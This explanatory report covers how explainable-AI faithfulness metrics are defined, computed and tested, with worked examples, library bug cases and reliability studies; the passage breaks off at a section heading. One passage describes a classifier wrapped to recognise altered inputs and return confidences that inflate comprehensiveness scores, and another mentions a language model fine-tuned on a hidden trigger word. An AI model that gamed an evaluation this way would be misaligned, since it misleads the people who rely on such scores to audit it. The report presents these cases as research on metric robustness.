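# Testing the metrics that score AI explanations: correct computation, stability across model updates, and resistance to manipulation

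## What is an explanation metric, and what would show that it works?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models too complicated for people to read. A neural network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative may have millions of parameters, and nobody can find the reason for one classification by looking through them. Researchers have therefore written separate programs, called explainers, that take a model and an input and return an explanation of the model's output. The explanation is usually an attribution, which gives each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for its contribution to that prediction.

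People act on attributions, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) describe two such uses in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A clinician uses an attribution to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A US creditor who turns down a loan is legally required to tell the applicant the principal reasons, which must match the factors the creditor actually scored. Both uses depend on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction.

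An explanation metric is a function that takes a model, an input and an explanation and returns a quality score, often for faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. Developers use the scores to choose between explainers, and *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that regulators will need dependable scores too, because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent.

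### Model, explainer, metric

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, describe producing and scoring an explanation as a chain of three functions. The model *f* turns an input *x* into a prediction *ŷ*. The explainer Φ uses the input, model and prediction to produce an explanation *ê*. The metric Ψ uses all of these to compute a score *q̂*.

$$f(x)=\hat y \qquad \Phi(x,f,\hat y)=\hat e \qquad \Psi(\hat e,x,f,\hat y)=\hat q$$

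The explainer and the metric also have settings, such as how many samples to draw or what to put in place of a removed word. Most faithfulness metrics rerun the model on altered inputs, so the model affects the score both through the explanation and through these extra runs.

A fault in the explainer, the evaluation software or the model can change the final score, and different faults can produce the same score but need different repairs. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that a review is positive, and the metric is the drop in confidence after the evaluator deletes the words the explainer highlighted. If confidence drops by only 0.05, the explainer may have highlighted the wrong words. It may also have highlighted the right ones, but a bug in the evaluation software deleted the neighbouring words instead. Or the explainer and the software could both be working correctly, but the model answers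 "positive" with high confidence to almost any text, including fragments.

A high score does not show that the model is sound either. If a classifier has learned to call a review positive whenever a certain studio's name appears, an explainer that highlights the name is correct and should score well. Someone judging by eye might blame the explainer for such an odd highlight. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person cannot confidently tell whether an unexpected heatmap comes from a faulty explainer or a flawed model.

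### How the common explainers work

The simplest method, gradient saliency, takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature at the actual input. A large value means that a small change in the feature would change the output a lot. Because the derivative is local, a feature that did much to raise the output can still get a value close to zero if the output has levelled off near its maximum.

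Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input *x′*, such as an all-black image, and moving in a straight line to the real input, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

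SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It treats the features as players who jointly produce the prediction, and pays each player the average of what it adds when it joins the others. With *d* features and *v(S)* for the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present, the attribution is

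$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

where *N* is the set of all features. The difficulty lies in *v*, since most models cannot run with a feature missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the usual ways round this. One can fill the gap with reference values, or average over the values that the missing features tend to take given the ones present. The two give the same attributions in general only if the features are independent of one another.

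LIME makes many altered copies of the input and records the model's prediction on each. It then fits a simple model, typically a linear one, to these predictions, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The simple model's coefficients serve as attributions. Because LIME draws the copies at random, two runs on the same input can give different attributions.

These methods can disagree without any of them containing a mistake. Suppose a credit score equals 3*a* + *b*, and an applicant differs from the baseline by 1 on *a* and by 5 on *b*. The gradient gives 3 to *a* and 1 to *b*, so *a* matters more. Integrated Gradients gives 3 to *a* and 5 to *b*, so *b* matters more, and SHAP with the same single baseline agrees. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, while the other two divide the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score among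 the inputs. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between explainers to choices like this. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explainers on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement this large is the main reason people want a metric for choosing between explanations.

### The main families of metrics

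DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that support the right answer. Here *m(x)* is the model's confidence in its predicted class on the full text, *m(e)* is its confidence in that class on only the words the explanation highlights, and *m(x∖e)* is its confidence in that class on the text without those words.

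$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus e) \qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(e)-m(x)$$

Published papers differ on the sign of sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues define it so that lower is better. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign so that higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This report uses the reversed sign from here on.

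Suppose the model is 0.90 confident on a full review, 0.40 without the highlighted words and 0.80 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, which is not a problem. Hsia and colleagues show that a model with confidence *c* on the full input can score at most *c* on comprehensiveness and at most 1 − *c* on sufficiency. Here the maximum scores are 0.90 and 0.10. A more confident model therefore has a higher maximum comprehensiveness and a lower maximum sufficiency, whatever the explainer does.

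Both formulas need a set of highlighted words, but an attribution gives each word a number, so someone has to choose a cut-off. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues took as many top-ranked words as human annotators had marked on average. As an alternative, they averaged the scores from five cut-offs: the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

A removal curve takes the same idea further. The evaluator removes features in order of importance, a few at a time, and plots the model's output against the share removed. The area under the curve summarises the result:

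$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{i}\frac{(\hat y_i+\hat y_{i+1})(p_{i+1}-p_i)}{2}$$

where *p* is the share removed and *ŷ* the output at that point. If confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.40 to 0.20 as the evaluator removes none, half and all of the features, the area is 0.475. A worse ordering that leaves confidence at 0.80 after the first half gives 0.675. A steep early fall is the sign of a good ordering, so a lower area is better. When the evaluator adds features back instead of removing them, a higher area is better.

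Faithfulness correlation uses the size of the attributions as well as their order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it over sets *S* of a fixed number of features. For each set, the evaluator replaces those features with baseline values, giving an altered input that can be written *x* with *S* removed, and notes how far the output falls. The metric is the correlation between that fall and the sum of the set's attributions:

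$$\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

A higher correlation is better. There are too many sets of features to test them all, so the evaluator samples some, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate. A correlation also ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten doesn't change the score. A related metric, infidelity, does penalise errors of scale, because it averages the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs.

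Maximum sensitivity is about stability. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, define it as the largest change in the explanation that any small change *δ* to the input can cause, within a radius *r*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\;\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|$$

Lower sensitivity is usually better, but only up to a point. An explainer that returned the same attribution for every input would get the best possible score, zero, without explaining anything. Yeh and colleagues caution that lowering sensitivity can push explanations towards this constant attribution.

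The remaining family compares an explanation with a known answer. For images, the answer may be an outline around the object, and the score is the area where the outline and the highlighted region overlap, divided by their combined area. For text, it may be the words that human readers marked. Agreement with people measures plausibility, but a model can reach the right verdict in a way no person would, so an explanation can match the human markings without reflecting how the model decided. For example, of the explainers that DeYoung and colleagues tried on ERASER's film reviews, attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how much it draws on each word) agreed best with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, 0.187 to 0.129.

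Faithfulness metrics also conflict with one another. In a demonstration on handwritten digits, Hedström and colleagues ranked three explainers with two faithfulness metrics, and the plain gradient came first on one and last on the other. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to another of the three. Such conflicts can arise when a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough to produce the model's prediction. An explanation that highlights only "superb" has excellent sufficiency, because that word alone produces the prediction, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero, because "wonderful" remains when "superb" is removed.

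### Inputs unlike any real data

Nearly all of these metrics run the model on texts with words removed or images with patches greyed out. These inputs are unlike real data and are called off-manifold, or "out-of-support" by Hsia and colleagues. A fall in confidence on such an input has two possible explanations. In the worked example, confidence dropped from 0.90 to 0.40 after the highlighted words were removed. The model may have lost the evidence it relied on, or it may be behaving erratically on text unlike any in its training data.

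Deleting words at random partly checks whether a score reflects only damage to the text. On the ERASER film reviews, removing words in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, about a third of LIME's 0.187, so such damage does not account for LIME's whole score. Some of the remaining score may still come from damage, because deleting the most emotive words may leave a stranger text than deleting random ones. LIME and most forms of SHAP also build their attributions from altered inputs. An explainer that works by deleting words may therefore have an advantage on a metric that does the same, whether or not either reveals much about the model's behaviour on ordinary reviews.

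One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on data with the same features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is a different model from the one that needed explaining. SHAP can avoid off-manifold inputs by averaging over realistic values for the missing features, but Sarpong and Commey note that this requires estimating how all the features depend on each other, which introduces its own errors.

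### Why nobody can simply check the answer

A classifier is easy to grade because its test data have labels, but there are no such labels for explanations. To know the true explanation of a neural network's prediction, people would have to know how the network reached it, and then they would not need the explainer. Synthetic data are of limited help. A researcher can plant a coloured square in every image of one class and treat the square as the correct explanation, but the network may have learned to use something else. Hedström and colleagues point out that only perfect knowledge of the model yields true labels.

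They call the consequence the Challenge of Unverifiability. An explanation cannot be checked against labels the way inputs and predictions can. Because the metric takes the explanation as its input, its score cannot be checked either. It is therefore impossible to test directly whether a metric is valid, meaning that it measures the property it is said to measure.

A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under equivalent conditions, which can be tested without knowing the correct answers. The evaluator keeps the explainer and the metric fixed, changes only the input or the model, and observes the effect on the prediction. The score should stay roughly the same when the change is too small to alter the predicted class, and it should move when the change is large enough to alter it. MetaQuantus, the test procedure of Hedström and colleagues, works on this principle.

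Consistency tests can rule a metric out, because a score that changes for no reason isn't measuring anything well. But passing them doesn't show that a metric works, since a metric that counted the vowels in the highlighted words would also pass.

Shanklin and colleagues think missing labels are only part of the problem. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because an attribution does not come with a statement of what it means about the model. The credit score of 3*a* + *b* supports their view. Even though the whole model is known, whether *a* or *b* should rank first depends on whether the applicant wants to know what a small change would achieve or why the score differs from the baseline. Even perfect labels would not resolve some disagreements between metrics, so validity has to be judged for a particular use.

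### Computation, time and an adversary

Although validity cannot be settled directly, a metric can fail in ways that anyone can observe. There are three tests to put it through.

The computation test is whether the software calculates what the metric's definition says. Maximum sensitivity shows how this can go wrong even before any programming error, because the name covers several formulas. Yeh and colleagues take the largest change in the explanation. Hedström and colleagues divide that change by the length of the input vector. Bhatt and colleagues compare the input only with nearby data points on which the model gives the same output. Dividing by length looks harmless, but it can reverse a ranking once the evaluator averages over inputs, as in this constructed case:

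| | Change on an input of length 1 | Change on an input of length 10 | Mean change | Mean after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Explainer B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Lower is better, so B scores better under the plain definition and A under the other. A team that reads one definition but computes the other will pick the wrong explainer, even though the model and both explainers work correctly.

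The time test is whether explanations and their scores hold up when someone retrains or updates the model. Suppose a company approves an explanation of the review classifier because its comprehensiveness is 0.50, then retrains the classifier on the same data. Accuracy is unchanged and confidence on the review is still 0.90. But the new model relies on other words, and deleting the old highlights now lowers its confidence only to 0.85, so the approved explanation scores 0.05. The metric and the explainer may both be working perfectly, since the model did change. The mistake was to assume the old score still applied. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which the choice of optimiser, the learning rate or the random starting weights influenced the explanations.

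The adversary test checks whether someone can keep the scores high while the explanation misleads or gets no better. Hsia and colleagues did this to comprehensiveness by wrapping a film-review classifier in a second program. This program recognised texts with words cut out and returned whatever confidence would produce a good score, but passed ordinary reviews to the original model. For explanations based on attention weights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4, and the explanations for ordinary reviews were typically the same as before. The software computed the metric correctly each time, but the higher scores did not reflect more faithful explanations.

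## Does the software compute what the metric's definition says?

Two programs produce an explanation's score, the explainer and the metric. Either can return a number that its published definition does not support, for four reasons. The definition may be wrong or leave something open, so that two careful programmers write different code from it. The code may also contain a mistake, replace an exact quantity such as an integral with a finite approximation, or estimate an average from a random sample.

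More computation reduces only some of these errors. Extra steps reduce approximation error and extra samples reduce sampling error, but neither usually fixes a coding mistake. If the definition is ambiguous, nobody can say the output is wrong until someone decides what the formula means.

### Definitions with parts missing

Quantus is a Python library of about thirty explanation metrics (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023). In its *User guidelines*, the developers warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified the implementations, and that differences from the originals are likely. Most of the original papers came without public source code. Some lack a mathematical definition of the metric or don't explain how its settings were chosen, so the programmer has to guess.

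The library has automated tests, and every new contribution is checked to make sure the tests cover enough of it. But these tests compare the code with the programmer's understanding of the metric, so if the programmer misread the paper, the test probably contains the same mistake. There are also few other implementations to check the code against. When Hedström, Weber and colleagues compared four libraries, Quantus had 27 metrics, Captum and AIX360 had two each, and TorchRay had one, so most of the 27 had no counterpart in the other three.

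### A check that anyone can do by hand

Integrated Gradients allows a simple test, because its attributions must add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input. Take the model *f* = 2*a* + *ab*, the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 3. The gradient is 2 + *b* for *a*, and *a* for *b*. Along the straight line from baseline to input both features equal *α*, so

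$$\phi_a=\int_0^1(2+\alpha)\,d\alpha=2.5 \qquad \phi_b=\int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=0.5$$

and the total is 3, as it should be.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points. With ten steps, and the gradient taken at the left end of each, the values of *α* are 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, which average 0.45 instead of 0.5. The program returns 2.45 and 0.45, which add up to 2.90, a shortfall of 0.10. For this function the shortfall with *n* steps is exactly 1/*n*, so a hundred steps would reduce it to 0.01. If the shortfall stayed at 0.10 as the number of steps increased, the tester should look for a bug, or for a mismatch between the baseline in the code and the one in the check.

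The check misses many errors. A program that swaps the two columns gives 0.5 to *a* and 2.5 to *b*, which still add up to 3, as does an even split of 1.5 each. A program that explains the wrong class also passes if the check uses the output for that same class. The check doesn't apply to gradient saliency, which gives 3 and 1 here, because its scores aren't meant to add up to any particular total.

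It also leaves the metric's own code untested, but the same function can help test that code. Suppose an explanation highlights only *a*, and treat the model's output as its confidence. Removing *a* takes the output from 3 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 3. Keeping only *a* gives an output of 2, so sufficiency is 2 − 3 = −1. A program that returns +1 for sufficiency may be using the opposite sign convention, and it is better to discover this before reporting results.

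### Sampling error in SHAP and LIME

Exact SHAP requires the model's output for every subset of features, more than a million subsets for 20 features, so most software samples instead. One method draws random orderings of the features, adds the features in each order, and credits each feature with the change it causes in the output. The example has only two orderings. If *a* is added first, it gets 2 and *b* gets 1. If *b* is added first, it gets 0 and *a* gets 3. The averages are 2.5 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the same as Integrated Gradients.

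A program that draws one ordering will return either 2 and 1 or 3 and 0. Both add up to 3, as the credits from any ordering must. The sum check therefore passes however few orderings the program samples, so it can't detect sampling error in this kind of SHAP. The typical error on *a* is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of orderings, so going from 25 orderings to 100 halves it from 0.10 to 0.05.

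LIME has the same sampling error, plus a second error that more samples will not remove. Its altered copies of this input are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with outputs 0, 2, 0 and 3. A straight-line fit that weights all four equally gives *a* a coefficient of 2.5 and *b* a coefficient of 0.5. If the random draw misses (0, 1), the fit gives 2 and 1 instead, which is sampling error. The fit to all four copies still predicts 2.75 for the actual input, where the model's output is 3, because no linear model can reproduce the *ab* term.

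| Program run on 2*a* + *ab* | *a* | *b* | Sum | Effect of more steps or samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Integrated Gradients or exact SHAP | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | None |
| Integrated Gradients, ten left-end steps | 2.45 | 0.45 | 2.90 | Error shrinks |
| SHAP, one random ordering | 2 or 3 | 1 or 0 | 3 | Error shrinks |
| Exact method with columns swapped | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | None |

Nobody can list every subset for a real model, so Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring the approximation error against a reference run with a larger compute budget. Rerunning the program with new random draws takes less computation and shows how much the results vary between runs, but it won't reveal an error that all the runs share. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't make it more accurate.

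Metrics also use sampling, which can bias their scores in one direction. To estimate maximum sensitivity, a program typically makes some random small changes to the input and keeps the largest resulting change in the explanation. This estimate can fall below the true maximum but can't exceed it, so taking fewer samples tends to produce a lower score, which looks better. If one in a hundred small changes causes a big jump in the explanation, ten random samples will miss every such change about 90 percent of the time, and 200 samples about 13 percent.

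### Networks with known answers

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) extended the hand-worked example to small neural networks. They set the networks' weights by hand instead of training them, so they knew how each network used its inputs, and they paired each network with synthetic data. Each network isolates one behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. Lee and colleagues then ran explainers from Captum, a popular library for PyTorch models, and measured the mean squared error between the attributions and the expected ones. The table gives some of the errors, averaged over five trials. Gradient × input is gradient saliency multiplied by the feature's value.

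| Hand-built network | What it isolates | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | SHAP by random orderings | LIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The simplest case | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Conflicting features | One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Pertinent negatives | A value of zero matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Feature interaction | A yes/no feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
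| Boolean OR | One true feature is enough | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Some of these errors are real weaknesses of the explainers. Gradient × input assigns zero attribution to any feature whose value is zero, even when that zero explains the prediction, as with a patient whose heart rate is 0. When the conflicting features cancel out, the gradients inside the network go to zero, so the gradient-based explainers assign zero attribution to both features.

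The 0.073 for SHAP on the interaction network is different. The model 2*a* + *ab* has the same kind of interaction, since *a* has a weight of 2 when *b* is 0 and of 3 when *b* is 1. Lee and colleagues work out the expected answer by setting *a* to zero first and *b* afterwards, which gives 3 to *a* and 0 to *b*. SHAP averages over both orders and gets 2.5 and 0.5, so even a perfect SHAP program would show an error against this answer key. (Integrated Gradients escapes because the network matches the formula only where *b* is exactly 0 or 1. SHAP runs the model at just those values, while Integrated Gradients also depends on what the network does in between.)

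One of the networks exposed a fault in Captum itself. The network is a classifier in which some features raise the raw scores of all classes by the same amount. Its last layer, softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so these features can't affect the prediction and should get zero attribution. The error, measured as the average squared attribution on these features, was 0.000 for six of the seven explainer versions and 62.9 for the seventh, DeepLIFT.

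DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a baseline input, and passes the differences back to the features. For classifiers like this one, its inventors suggested explaining the raw scores and then normalising by subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. A feature that adds 1 to every class's score then gets 1 − 1 = 0. Captum applied this normalisation when a user explained the probabilities, but not when they explained the raw scores. When Lee and colleagues switched to the raw scores, the error fell to 0.991, and when they added the normalisation, it fell to 0.000. The error therefore came from the software rather than from DeepLIFT's design.

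On a network trained in the ordinary way for the same task, the faulty version scored 0.002. Testing only trained networks would have missed the fault, which is a strong argument for building some by hand. However, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer's results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. The answer key is also less certain for a trained network. In their image tests, three explainers put about 95 percent of the attribution inside the shape that a convolutional network had to recognise. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to about 50 percent. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the network had learned to use the background, which would mean that the explainers were right and the answer key was wrong.

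Their text test also has a small ambiguity in how the metric is defined. They fine-tuned a language model to give one fixed response whenever a rare trigger word appears in the prompt. As they describe it, the metric divides the attribution on the trigger word by the positive attribution on the other words, which would mean dividing by zero if an explanation put everything on the trigger word. But an explainer that removes parts of the prompt one at a time scored exactly 1.000 over 1,000 prompts, so the code presumably counts the trigger word in the denominator too.

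Other test suites define the correct answers differently. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values* (2025) scores explainers on Boolean formulae and takes the correct importance of each variable from a formal theory of causation. The same explainer could do well on one suite and badly on another.

### A dispute over what counts as a bug

Formal explainers promise more than an estimate. They translate the model into logic and return a set of features that guarantees the prediction. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, sets out the definition. For an input *v* and a model *κ*, a set *X* of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with *v* on those features gets the same prediction:

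$$\forall x:\;\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow \kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose values someone could change to get a different prediction.

A guarantee this strict is easy to refute because one counterexample is enough. The tester searches for an input that agrees with *v* on the listed features but gets a different prediction. To check whether any listed feature is unnecessary, the tester drops each one in turn and searches again.

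*Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2025) checks explanations from PyXAI, a Python library that explains models made of decision trees, against these definitions. It reports incorrect explanations on most of the datasets analysed. It counts feature sets that were not sufficient separately from those that were sufficient but included an unnecessary feature.

PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* and admitted one bug. PyXAI handled tied votes wrongly in random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. If a forest answers "negative" on a tie but the explainer counts a tie as "positive", the explainer may certify some features as enough for "positive" even though certain inputs with those features end in a tie and get "negative". The developers fixed this and said that such cases did not look frequent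 in the study's results.

They attributed most of the other discrepancies to a different definition. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions inside the trees, such as "*A* is greater than 5", and the study used the input's exact feature values. In the developers' example, the forest answers "positive" if *A* is above 5 and at most 30, or if *A* is above 5 and *B* is false. The input has *A* = 25 and *B* false. By the study's definition there is one explanation, *A* = 25, which settles the matter whatever *B* is. PyXAI finds two:

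- *A* is above 5 and at most 30.
- *A* is above 5 and *B* is false.

The study would mark the explanation that mentions *B* as wrong, because *B* is unnecessary once *A* is known to be exactly 25. The developers answer that this explanation covers inputs the others leave out, such as *A* = 40 with *B* false. They also object that some of the study's examples left out the rules linking the conditions, which they call the domain theory. Without these rules, the solver may allow a case in which *A* is above 30 but not above 5.

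The developers' definition is reasonable, but given their documentation, so is the study's reading. PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons* defines an abductive explanation as a subset of the characteristics of the input, and its example uses exact values such as *A*₁ = 4. The tie-breaking fault was a coding error under either reading. The disputed cases, which the developers call numerous, come from an ambiguous definition, so a single count of "incorrect explanations" would combine coding errors with disagreements over the definition.

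Correct code can also start giving wrong results when a library it depends on changes. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, newer versions of XGBoost, a library that trains tree models, changed how they store the base score, a starting value that the model adds before it applies any trees. PyXAI then made incorrect predictions and gave incorrect explanations until its developers adapted it. For example, in a yes/no classifier, a base score of 0.2 becomes ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If the trees add 1.00, the total is −0.39 and the model answers "no". A program that dropped the base score would get a total of 1.00 and explain a "yes" instead. Before relying on an explainer that rebuilds the model internally, a user can check that the rebuilt model makes the same predictions as the original. This check needs no known correct answers and is worth repeating after every software update.

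### Comparing libraries

Testers who don't know the correct output can run two independent programs and check whether they agree. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026) does this for a network that detects a heart-conduction disorder in ECG recordings with 96.98 percent accuracy. The paper compares Integrated Gradients from two libraries, TSInterpret, which relies on Captum, and SIGN-XAI-2, which relies on Zennit. Both runs used an all-zero baseline and 50 steps, but they distributed the attribution noticeably differently over the same recording.

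Standard Integrated Gradients involves no random draws, so sampling can't be the reason. The libraries may have computed attributions for different outputs (the raw score in one case and the probability in the other), placed the steps differently or processed the results differently afterwards. One of them may also have a bug. Sarpong and Commey suggest that the tester first confirm that both programs explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare the baselines and the treatment of missing features, and then measure each program's approximation error. The tester should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match.

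Agreement between two libraries is weaker evidence that their results are correct when the libraries share code. For example, TSInterpret and Captum should agree on Integrated Gradients because one runs the other's code, so any bug in that code would appear in both.

### Changes with a known effect

A tester who doesn't know the correct score can also make a change whose effect on the score follows from the metric's definition, then check for that effect. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, the tester can reorder the columns in a table of loan applicants and rearrange the model's inputs and the baseline to match. The predictions stay the same, so each column should keep its attribution, and the metric should return the same score. A metric with a bug that deletes the column next to the highlighted one will usually fail this test, because reordering gives the columns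 new neighbours. With text, where word order matters to the model, the tester has to add a step that restores the original order before the model reads the words.

Reordering the columns can also expose a choice that isn't in the metric's definition. Suppose three columns have attributions of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the metric removes the top two. If the program breaks ties by taking the first column, the score depends on the column order.

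Other changes test other parts of the code. If the tester adds a column that the model ignores, SHAP and Integrated Gradients should give it zero. If the tester doubles the model's output, both methods' attributions should double, and so should comprehensiveness for the same highlighted features. If the explainer uses sampling, the tester has to allow for variation between runs. A program can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the program that swaps the columns of 2*a* + *ab* swaps them again after reordering, so *a* still gets 0.5 and the program passes the reordering test.

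The relation being tested has to follow from the metric's definition. Otherwise, a failed test may not mean there is a bug. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) changes one feature at a time and checks whether the prediction responds in line with that feature's attribution, across several models that perform about equally well. Integrated Gradients can fail such a test even when it is computed exactly. It ranked *b* first for the applicant with the credit score 3*a* + *b*, although a one-unit change in *a* moves that score three times as much as a one-unit change in *b*.

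### Correct and still misleading

Software that passes all of these tests may still compute the wrong quantity. For example, the gradient and Integrated Gradients give different attributions for 2*a* + *ab*, and both are exact. A test with a known answer assumes one definition, so it can't show that the definition suits the purpose.

Marques-Silva argues that SHAP's attributions can mislead decision-makers because of the way SHAP assigns a value to each set of features, rather than because of the Shapley formula that divides the total among the features. A program could therefore compute SHAP exactly and still produce misleading attributions.

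Quantus warns that a correctly computed metric may not measure the quality it is used to measure. Its example is entropy, which measures how widely an attribution is spread over the features. Some researchers use entropy to measure how complex an explanation is. A programmer can verify that the code computes entropy correctly, but it would take an experiment to find out whether people understand low-entropy explanations more easily.

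## Does a metric give consistent scores and tell good explanations from bad ones?

A metric's scores may be of little use even when software computes them exactly as defined. The metric might rank SHAP above the plain gradient on one photograph and below it on the next, or give random noise the same score as a good explanation. Studies, mostly of metrics for image classifiers, have found evidence of both faults.

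### Treating images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychology. When several psychologists score the same patients, a statistician can measure how far they agree without knowing the right scores. Here each image plays the part of a psychologist. It yields a ranking of the explainers, according to the scores their attributions get on that image. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far the rankings agree:

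$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between images and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected from random rankings. If every image gives the same ranking, alpha is 1, and if the rankings are random it is about 0. Researchers often treat a value below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and applied four explainers, including SHAP and gradient × input. They added an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network, so a good metric should rank it last.

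They tested two versions of the removal curve. One replaces the most important pixels first and averages the fall in confidence over *L* steps:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

where *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* replacements. If confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.40 to 0.20, the result is (0.50 + 0.70)/3 = 0.40, and higher is better. The other version replaces the least important pixels first. Confidence should then hardly move, so lower is better. A third metric, single-pixel faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the fall in confidence with that pixel's attribution.

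Removed pixels have to be replaced with some colour, so each metric was run twice, once with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours. The table gives alpha over 10,000 test images. The removal metrics replaced 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels.

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
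| Most important pixels first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The best value, 0.48, means that the rankings differed between images about half as much as random rankings would. It drops to 0.37 without the edge detector, which this metric consistently ranked low. Including the edge detector raises the agreement but doesn't help anyone choose between the real explainers.

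The average scores over all the images were no more reliable. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient × input scored best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed and the edge detector scored best. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of a single colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

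Shanklin and colleagues describe any faithfulness metric by which comparisons it makes, how it assesses each one, and how it combines the assessments. The two removal metrics both average a fall in confidence, so they differ mainly in their comparisons, and that difference was enough to reverse the ranking.

SHAP's scores on the two removal metrics had a correlation of +0.77 across images. A high score is good on one metric and bad on the other, so SHAP tended to score well on one metric for the same images where it scored badly on the other. A likely reason is that the model loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed. Both scores would then partly measure how fragile the model's prediction is, which doesn't depend on the explainer.

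A low alpha doesn't prove that the metric is faulty. If SHAP explained frogs better and the gradient explained trucks better, even a perfect metric would rank them differently on different images, and alpha would be low. Alpha would also be low if all the explainers were about equally good. Whatever the cause, a low alpha means that the average score over a dataset is a poor guide to which explainer will do best on the next image. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network on a single task, and they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than a general conclusion about these metrics.

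### Metrics that remove nothing

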